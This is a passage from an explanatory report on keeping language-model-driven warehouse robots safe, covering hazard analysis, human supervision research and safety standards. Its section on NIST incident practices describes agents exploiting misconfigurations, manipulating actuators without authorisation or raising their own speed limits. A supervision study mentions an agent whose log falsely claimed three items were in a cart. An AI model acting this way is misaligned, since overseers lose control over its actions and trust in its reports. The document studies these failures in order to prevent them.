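Suppose the robot's brakes lose 1% of their remaining force every week, and an alarm sounds if a weekly measurement is more than 5% below the previous one. The alarm will never sound, but after a year the brakes will have lost 41% of their force. The robot used to stop in 0.95 metres, so if it still starts braking at that distance from somebody, it will hit them. An alarm that compared each measurement with the brakes' original force would sound in the sixth week.

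There appear to be no published reports of accidents caused by unnoticed gradual wear in a machine run by a language model. But a planner that learns from recent logs could miss such wear, as the alarm did, because each week's braking would look normal compared with the week before.

Software can change a machine's behaviour more abruptly, and sometimes in a part nobody meant to change. Khalastchi's team had programmed the robot Alice to answer people with fixed replies and then turn away. When they added a language model to make the replies more natural, Alice took longer to prepare them, so the team let the speech and the movement run separately. A man later declined Alice's invitation to play a game. Alice turned away, paused, said "No worries, it's all good", paused again and drove off, which made it look offended.

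The words and the movement were both correct, so a test of either one alone would have passed. In a warehouse, the same change could make a robot start reversing before it announces the move. Khalastchi recommends specifying the order wherever it matters, for example by starting the movement only once the speech has begun.

The team also saved the language model's interpretations of commands so that the robot could reuse them without calling the model again. Khalastchi points out that this could make an incorrect interpretation permanent. A mistake the model might make once in a thousand attempts would recur every time somebody used the same phrase.

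### Several machines at once

A guardrail usually protects people from one machine. In a narrow warehouse aisle, two robots could approach a worker from opposite ends and each stop half a metre away, as their rules require. The worker would be trapped, and each robot might wait for the way ahead to clear. The warehouse would need another rule that keeps one end of an occupied aisle open, and a program that tracks both robots to enforce it.

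Machines can also pass errors to each other. Suppose one robot mistakes a reflection for clear floor and adds this to a shared map. A second robot's planner reads the map and reports that the aisle is clear. The first robot's software then takes this as confirmation, even though both reports come from the same observation. Khalastchi suggests that a single robot's memory should store each claim with its source, time and level of confidence, and record whether anyone has verified it. This would help with shared maps too.

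Both warehouse cases are hypothetical. No one seems to have documented accidents caused by several language models running machines together, perhaps because few sites run many such machines. A fleet of 50 robots contains 1,225 pairs, so testing each robot alone leaves many possible interactions untested.

### What hazard analysis can find

Safety engineers have methods for finding dangers before anything goes wrong. One method common in the chemical industry is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a structured examination of a planned or existing process. A team goes through the design one part at a time and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Combining "map update" with "late" gives the out-of-date map in Or's example.

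HAZOP works well when something departs from the design but is less suited to cases where everything goes as designed, such as the two robots that trap a worker. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA for AI systems partly because layers of control can create danger even when every component behaves as intended.

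*RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps. In the warehouse, they might go as follows:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury. The hazard is a robot that is moving with less clear floor ahead than it needs to stop.
2. Draw the control structure. The supervisor instructs the planner, the planner commands the motor controller, and the scanner and map send information back.
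3. Find the unsafe commands. The table does this for one command, "enter aisle 7".
4. Work out why somebody or something might give an unsafe command.
5. Write requirements that would prevent it.

STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The planner gives it when it shouldn't | Someone is in the aisle | A fresh scan must show enough clear floor before the robot enters |
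| The planner doesn't give it when it should | The robot is blocking a fire exit and aisle 7 is the only way to clear it | Staff can move the robot without the planner |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Another robot hasn't left the aisle yet | The robot waits until the other one confirms that it has left |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot keeps going after the scanner has stopped sending data | Permission to drive expires after half a second unless new data arrives |

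In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the planner would send the robot in while someone is there. In STPA, a controller's process model is its picture of what it controls, and here that picture comes from the map. The map may be old, or a stack of pallets may be hiding the person. The planner may also have misheard "seventeen" as "seven". The analysts can identify Or's silent failure this way before it happens to any robot.

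The analysts also don't need to imagine every way in which a person can be hard to detect. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action by assuming the worst surroundings in a given context. If the analysts assume that someone is in the aisle and isn't on the map, they have covered people who are kneeling, lying down or standing behind a pallet. They still have to know that people enter the aisle. If nobody had thought of the cleaner, the table would have no row about a wet floor.

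Researchers have begun to try STPA on systems that contain language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to a safety-analysis tool built around one and found several hazards that would be missed by analysing only the target system, as is usual. For example, the tool might fail to log a call to the model, its written principles might change between runs, or it might email a report before anyone had resolved the errors in it. A warehouse operator who used such a tool to analyse robots could rely on a faulty analysis without knowing it.

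*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine how AI developers deploy their most advanced models, and reports dangerous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address. A language model generated the candidate explanations for each unsafe command, which saves a lot of work, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The human review matters because a model may miss the same dangers when it analyses a system as when it runs one.

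Khalastchi proposes a shorter review called TRACE. The reviewer changes one fact, such as whether the visitor has already met the host, and follows it through the design to the point where it should change the robot's action. He tried it on a published system in which a language model writes the robot's plan, and found that the system was able to ask the user for clarification but might never do so.

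These trials show that the methods find real gaps in designs, but not how many gaps the analysts missed, since a list of hazards includes only the ones someone found. Owners could learn more by comparing an old analysis with the incidents that followed it.

### Foreseeable in kind

The engineers could have prevented the Lynk & Co crash without predicting it in detail, by expecting the voice system to sometimes pick the wrong device and protecting every device that could cause an accident. Most of the failures above are foreseeable in this sense, because an owner can prepare for each kind without knowing when or where it will happen. Maps go out of date, brakes wear, two models make the same mistake, and people point at things without naming them.

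Other failures are hard to foresee even in kind. Khalastchi's team knew that the language model would slow Alice down, but apparently didn't consider that a pause between turning and speaking could carry meaning. An analyst would have needed to ask how the robot's timing would look to a stranger, and neither the speech specification nor the movement specification would have prompted that question. Failures may be just as hard to foresee when several learned systems respond to one another, because nobody has much experience of how such systems interact.

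For failures like these, owners have to rely on protections that limit the harm whatever the cause. If a robot and its load weigh 500 kilograms together, slowing them from 1.2 to 0.6 metres per second cuts their kinetic energy from 360 joules to 90. That makes any collision less severe, including one that nobody foresaw. A fence that keeps people out of the aisles also protects them whatever made the robot go wrong, as long as the robot can't break through it.

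An incident can also make an unforeseen failure familiar, but only to people who hear about it. Lynk & Co announced its update the day after the crash. Drivers of other cars tried the command themselves and found out whether their cars had the same weakness.

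## Can human supervisors catch what guardrails miss?

A person watching the warehouse robot might notice that a cleaner has just mopped the floor, or that the robot has picked up the wrong pallet, even if nobody built a check for either. This is a good reason to have human supervisors, which official guidance often recommends. But a supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the robot does harm, and this can be harder when the guardrail works nearly all the time.

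### Three ways to supervise

People can approve each action in advance, watch the robot with the power to stop it, or review its work afterwards.

| | Approving each action | Watching with power to stop | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must see | The plan and the current state of the aisle | The robot and its surroundings, all the time | The robot's actions, its sensor readings and the result |
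| What they must understand | What the plan would cause in that aisle | Where the robot is heading, and whether that is normal | Why the robot acted as it did, and whether it could do harm next time |
| What they must do | Approve, change or refuse | Press stop or take over | Undo the action or correct the system |
| Time available | As long as the robot can safely wait | Often a second or less | Until the damage spreads or the robot repeats the mistake |

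Approving each action takes a lot of people. If 50 warehouse robots each receive 200 instructions a day, a single supervisor on an eight-hour shift has 2.9 seconds for each approval. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the warehouse needs seven supervisors. An approval can also go out of date, because somebody may walk into the aisle just after the supervisor approves the plan.

A supervisor watching the robot has to react quickly. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 1.8 metres before it starts braking. Braking takes another 0.45 metres and the usual margin adds 0.2 metres, so the robot needs 2.45 metres of clear floor, compared with 0.95 metres when it brakes automatically. For a supervisor to stop it within 0.95 metres, the robot could go no faster than about 0.46 metres per second.

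A supervisor could respond within 1.5 seconds only if they were already looking at the robot and sure what to do. If they spent five seconds looking at another screen, the robot would travel six metres further. Drivers of partly automated cars tend to react slowly when they have to resume control, according to *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*. Supervisors may also wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant gave a robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself from a wall because it sometimes managed to. Waiting is sensible when the robot is stuck, but a moving warehouse robot would cover 12 to 24 metres in that time.

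People who review a robot's actions afterwards can't stop an injury as it happens, but they have time to compare the robot's map with camera footage. They may discover, before anyone gets hurt, that it has been relying on old maps for weeks.

### What automation does to the person watching

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that people cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more measurements than they can, and does so faster. Companies automate a plant because a computer controls it better than the operator did, and then they ask the operator to check the computer. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

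The work is also too dull to do well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The warehouse's 50 robots cause about 500 demands a year. If the guardrail fails on 1% of them, a supervisor who watches for eight hours every day would wait nearly 600 hours between misses.

A more reliable guardrail makes the supervisor less alert to the failures that remain. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even people monitoring unreliable automation detected fewer failures than people who did the task by hand.

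Manual skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge explains that an experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency hasn't had that preparation and often has to take unusual actions. In the warehouse, someone who hasn't driven a robot by remote control for a year might have to back it away from a person it has pinned against a shelf.

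Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a robot's brakes weaken and its controller compensates by braking earlier, the robot's stops look normal until the controller can't compensate any further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor such changes themselves and fail in an obvious way.

### Too much trust and too little

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by not checking a robot that needs checking. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped, often because it has raised false alarms.

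False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a guardrail rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the warehouse guardrail sounds an alarm for every dangerous instruction and also for 1% of harmless ones. With 10,000 instructions a day, it would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 1.4 real ones. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm would be right 73 times out of 74, so supervisors would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

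*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The paper also argues that trust should be specific to particular functions and situations. If a guardrail reliably detects people who are standing but often misses people who are kneeling, a supervisor who trusts it moderately in both cases will check too much when people are standing and too little when they are kneeling.

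### The evacuation experiment

People may keep trusting a machine even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a room and then staged a fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot". For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

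While each volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot directing them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in the other direction and had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

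Another 16 people took part in smaller variations. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and the robot pointed others to a dark room with furniture in the way. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the variations still followed it.

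Robinette and his colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers may also have suspected that the fire wasn't real. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that a convincing fake emergency is hard to stage when people know they are in an experiment.

In other studies, people did not always defer to robots. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a later simulation in which most people followed a crowd running towards a different exit instead of following the robot. But in the calmer setting of *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to side with a home healthcare robot when it contradicted a person's memory, and many did so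 even when they suspected a malfunction.

### How people supervise language-model agents

Most of the recent experiments involve software agents, which write code or use websites, so the results can only suggest how people would supervise a robot. Many of these agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless.

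Anthropic had a research company show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which itself relies on a trained classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. If the testers' successes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Commands that look harmless to software may often look harmless to people too, which would be another common-cause failure.

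Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People may approve requests without thinking partly because the requests contain so little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Similarly, the request "Go to aisle 7?" in a warehouse wouldn't show whether anyone is in the aisle.

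Scrutiny also seems to decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of the reviews and the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify approving more of it.

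### Confidence without accuracy

People do better when they have time and can run their own tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two studies differ in many ways, but participants in this one could read the requirements, try their own inputs and take as long as they liked. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

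The participants judged their own success poorly. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that supervising a robot well requires knowing the aisles and the machines, and that familiarity with the model doesn't make up for a lack of that knowledge.

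A fluent account of an agent's work can make people more confident in wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the wrong answer. In the paper's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

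Overtrust may be a greater problem with robots that talk. The systematic review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) concludes that language models often worsen overtrust in robots, and that human-like cues can lead people to expect more than the system can reliably do.

### Where supervision works

Supervisors have a much better chance of catching what guardrails miss when the machine acts slowly, its actions are reversible, and they can observe the result without relying on the machine's own reports. The Mars rover drove slowly, and its engineers could check the results independently. Driving into soft sand may be irreversible, but the engineers could correct the plan before the rover moved.

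Bainbridge makes a similar distinction for industrial plants. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, such as an interlock. She argues that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

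Human help suits a robot that gets stuck, because the robot can usually wait. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. The supervisors also had to check the robot's labels for the objects it detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved or had stopped covering new ground. In the third, a program trained on past missions requested help when the robot seemed unlikely to recover alone and a person seemed likely to help. The table shows the averages.

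| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time could be chance, but the trained program clearly let people achieve more with fewer interruptions. However, it was designed for exploration, and a safety alarm needs a different rule. A program that alerts people only when they are likely to help might not alert them to a danger that people have handled badly before. In that case, the robot should stop by itself.

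### Designs that help supervisors

Reducing the number of requests has the best support. Jiang and colleagues measured the benefit directly. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study also suggests that a warehouse should limit how many approvals one person handles in a row, but none of these studies tested such a limit.

Supervisors could also approve whole plans instead of single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users seem to read plans more carefully, but this doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another one. If each of the 50 robots submitted one plan a day, the supervisor would have 9.6 minutes to review each plan, instead of 2.9 seconds for each action.

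Another way to save effort is to send people only the doubtful cases, which requires a system that can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 10,000 instructions a day, the difference would be 960 reviews.

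Supervisors can also be misled by a system's own reports, which separate instruments would let them check. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, an agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Bainbridge repeats a suggestion that operators should get the main measurements through displays wired directly to the sensors, so that a computer fault can't remove or alter them. In the warehouse, a ceiling camera could show a person who is missing from the robot's map. The reasoning is strong, but these experiments didn't compare supervisors with and without such instruments.

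Forced checks are less certain to work. Plants have long required operators to write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A better check would require the supervisor to report something they can find out only by looking, such as how many people are visible in the aisle. This check would also need testing, because supervisors might start to guess.

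Some indirect evidence supports practice with injected faults. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had performed, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Some of that improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. The effect of an obvious failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. This suggests that drills should be frequent, though the numbers are small and obvious failures made no difference to later performance overall.

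Bainbridge recommends simulators to keep operators in practice, and a short period of manual control in each shift where possible. She warns against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice from ordinary work.

A warehouse could run a drill every week in a closed aisle, with a dummy in the robot's path and the automatic braking set to respond only at the last moment. The owner could count how often the supervisor stops the robot in time. As in tests of a guardrail, 29 successes in a row would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the supervisor misses fewer than 10% of such cases. This holds only if the drills come without warning and look like an ordinary shift.

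## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

Proofs, tests and drills may satisfy the warehouse owner, but an inspector, an insurer or a court will usually compare them with official guidance and technical standards. These documents cover the protective equipment around a machine in detail. They contain much less about language models, and most of it is about keeping the model out of that equipment.

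### What nine agencies advise industrial plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in that setting. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that a model can give operators a plausible but false answer.

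They use "safety" to mean functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. A model therefore shouldn't decide whether a reactor is too hot to keep feeding, or whether an aisle is clear enough for a robot to enter at full speed. It may propose a production schedule or a route if something else keeps the result within safe limits.

The agencies add conditions for models outside the safety function. Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. Manual control helps only if the operators have kept in practice. The agencies also prefer designs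 where the plant sends data out to the AI system, so the AI has no permanent connection into the plant.

A model outside the safety function can still disrupt a plant, as GPT-5 nano did when its setpoint changes made the simulated acetone plant stop early. Each such stop relies on a protective system that will sometimes fail.

The agencies want evidence from tests run first on separate equipment, then on realistic equipment that isn't in production. They also want owners to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real ones. They don't specify what results would be good enough. They acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict standards for critical infrastructure. The guidance is advice, so an owner can't obtain a certificate for following it.

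### The October 2026 incident practices

Owners also need a plan for when a model does something nobody asked for. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to such incidents. The publication's title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use it for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

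NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents working for long periods with little supervision. It "may also apply to deployers", which could include a warehouse operator. It defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include an agent manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways. It defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't.

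The warehouse's planner would cause a control incident if it raised its own speed limit without being told to, but not if it did so because of text an attacker had printed on a label, since the agencies count actions caused by an attacker as instructed. Or's silent failure, in which the robot enters a blocked aisle because it relies on an old map, would probably not count either, because the robot is carrying out its task and no control has been compromised. An owner who recorded only control incidents could therefore miss the failures most likely to hurt someone.

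Several of the practices suit machines well. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list, and build a way to stop it quickly. They should design these controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Both people and AI systems should test the controls before use, but AI systems should do so only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

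Under the later practices, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have a policy for shutting agents down when a control or monitor fails, and should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. Shutting down a warehouse robot requires bringing the machine to a safe state as well as ending the program.

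In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that the practices are written for laboratories, while about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 reached outside parties. NIST may address this, as it is considering separate guidance on malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

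### What functional safety requires

IEC 61508, whose four bands of failure probability determined how many tests a guardrail needs, also has a lot to say about how engineers should build a protective system. For the warehouse robot, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the hazards and estimate the risk of each.
2. Define a safety function, such as "stop the robot before it reaches a person", and decide how reliable it must be.
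3. Design the hardware and software by methods suited to that reliability.
4. Check each stage of the design against the one before, and then test the whole.
5. Have people with enough independence assess the result.
6. Analyse the effect of every later change before making it.

Engineers can use records of similar relays to estimate how often a relay will fail. Software fails because of mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code, not wear. IEC 61508 deals with these mistakes mainly by controlling how people write and check the software. At its stricter levels, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and to a test that checks it.

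A language model fits this process badly. No identifiable part of its billions of parameters implements "stop for people", so engineers can't trace that requirement to specific parameters. When the model makes a mistake, they can't fix it by editing a line of code, and training the model further may change its behaviour elsewhere. If the developer updates the model without telling the warehouse, nobody there can analyse the change before it takes effect.

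The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in a table of software techniques, but only for correcting faults. It makes no recommendation about this use at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Engineers who use a technique with that mark are expected to justify it in detail, so the entry is not a ban on AI, as people sometimes claim it is. The entry doesn't cover models that plan routes, and it predates today's language models by more than a decade. The standard's ordinary requirements for specification, review and traceability are a larger obstacle, because a language model can't meet them. The International Electrotechnical Commission has been working on a third edition, so a buyer should ask which edition a supplier used.

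ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more specific. It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function. In the warehouse, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the protective system | A model decides whether the robot must brake |
| B | Helps engineers develop the protective system | A model drafts the braking program |
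| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model plans routes, which changes how often the robot has to brake for people |
| D | Works outside it and can't affect it | A model on a separate computer writes stock reports |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody has identified such methods. A general-purpose language model used at level A seems to belong in Class III. The same model used at level C needs much less justification, as long as the protective system can handle the demands the model places on it.

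TR 5469 is a technical report that contains information but no requirements, so nobody can comply with it in the usual sense. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. If a supplier cites TS 22440, the buyer should ask whether the supplier worked from a draft or a published version.

### Standards for robots

The main standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, date from 2025 and replaced editions from 2011. The first covers the robot itself, and the second covers its installation, including any fences, tools and shared work areas around it. The new editions include most of an earlier specification on robots that work beside people. Both standards require the functions that protect people to reach a stated reliability, whatever software plans the robot's movements.

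These standards mostly cover robot arms. A wheeled robot that carries pallets comes under ISO 3691-4:2023, the current standard for driverless industrial trucks. It requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If 50 robots ran day and night, that limit would allow about one such failure every two years across the fleet. The limit covers faults in the detection system, but a working scanner can also miss a person because they are behind a stack of pallets.

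The detection tests use two cylinders instead of a dummy. One is 600 millimetres long and lies across the robot's path, and the other is 400 millimetres tall and stands upright. Both are low, so they are better suited than the upright dummy described earlier to finding a robot that misses kneeling people. The tests do not check whether the planner interprets its instructions correctly.

Existing safety standards fit humanoid robots less well, because the usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power, and that makes a humanoid fall over. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

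### The European rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, manufacturers of new machines must still meet the 2006 directive it replaces.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the Regulation requires an independent body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This rule clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse. It is less clear whether the rule covers a detector whose training ended at the factory, and manufacturers have an incentive to argue that it doesn't. A planner outside the safety function wouldn't need this assessment.

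The Regulation also requires a learning machine's control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, let people correct it at all times, and record data about safety-related decisions made by software. The manufacturer must define the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and nothing the machine learns may change those limits in a way that creates a hazard.

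The EU has changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act has two lists of product laws. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, AI safety components in products covered by the first list, such as toys and medical devices, have to meet the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems. For products covered by the second list, such as cars and aircraft, the EU brings in the AI requirements through each product's own law. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved machinery from the first list to the second. The European Commission now has to write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

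Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers from proving the same thing under two laws. Trade unions object that it leaves workers with less protection. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

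They argue that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. This seems too strong, since the Regulation does require records of safety-related decisions by software. But a manufacturer only has to keep those records for a year and show them to the authorities on request, so the forklift driver might never see them. The AI Act also goes further on training data and quality management.

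The delay probably matters less than Ståhl and Romani suggest. The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for products on the first list to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then anyway. They are more convincing when they point out that nobody yet knows which safeguards will carry over. In the meantime, manufacturers can use technical standards written for the AI Act, but those standards can't create duties that the law doesn't contain.

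Plants may face an earlier deadline than machine builders. High-risk AI systems used in critical infrastructure have to comply from 2 December 2027.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task doesn't count unless its failure could endanger people. A route planner could fall on either side, because it automates a task but a bad route could lead to an injury. A manufacturer with an independent braking layer can argue that a bad plan endangers nobody, because the layer would stop the machine. An independent layer may therefore reduce the legal requirements for the model as well as the physical risk, although regulators would have to check that the layer really is independent.

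### A safety case for the warehouse robot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's owner makes a claim, explains why it follows from smaller claims, and supplies evidence for each of those. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit new technology because they don't prescribe a design.

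Suppose the warehouse claims that its 50 robots will together hit no more than one person in five years. The claim covers speeds up to 1.2 metres per second, dry and level floors, lowered loads and trained adults. If the robots cause 500 demands a year in total, the braking layer may fail on one demand in 2,500. The argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
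|---|---|---|---|
| The layer controls every movement | The planner has no other route to the motors | Wiring inspection, and attempts to command the motors from the planner's computer | A maintenance port bypasses the layer |
| The layer stops the robot in time | The program permits only speeds from which the robot can stop | A proof, brake measurements and 7,500 staged demands without a failure | The floor was drier in the tests than it is in winter |
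| The scanner detects people | It meets the standard and works in these aisles | A certificate, and tests with dummies standing, kneeling and lying down | People kneel behind stacks of pallets |
| The robot causes no harm once it has stopped | It can't stop where it blocks an exit | A marked map, checked on foot | Somebody opens a new exit and nobody updates the map |
| All this stays true | Staff notice changes and act on them | Weekly brake tests, a log of demands and control over updates | A supplier updates the software without notice |

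Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The owner has to answer each one or weaken the claim. If people do kneel behind pallets, more tests in an open aisle won't answer the doubt. The owner can limit the height of the stacks, make the robot slow down beside them, or exclude aisles with stacked pallets from the claim.

The 7,500 demands come from the 3/*p* rule and would take just over a year at 20 a day. A strong proof and an inspection of the program might justify starting with fewer, as Bloomfield and Rushby's method allows.

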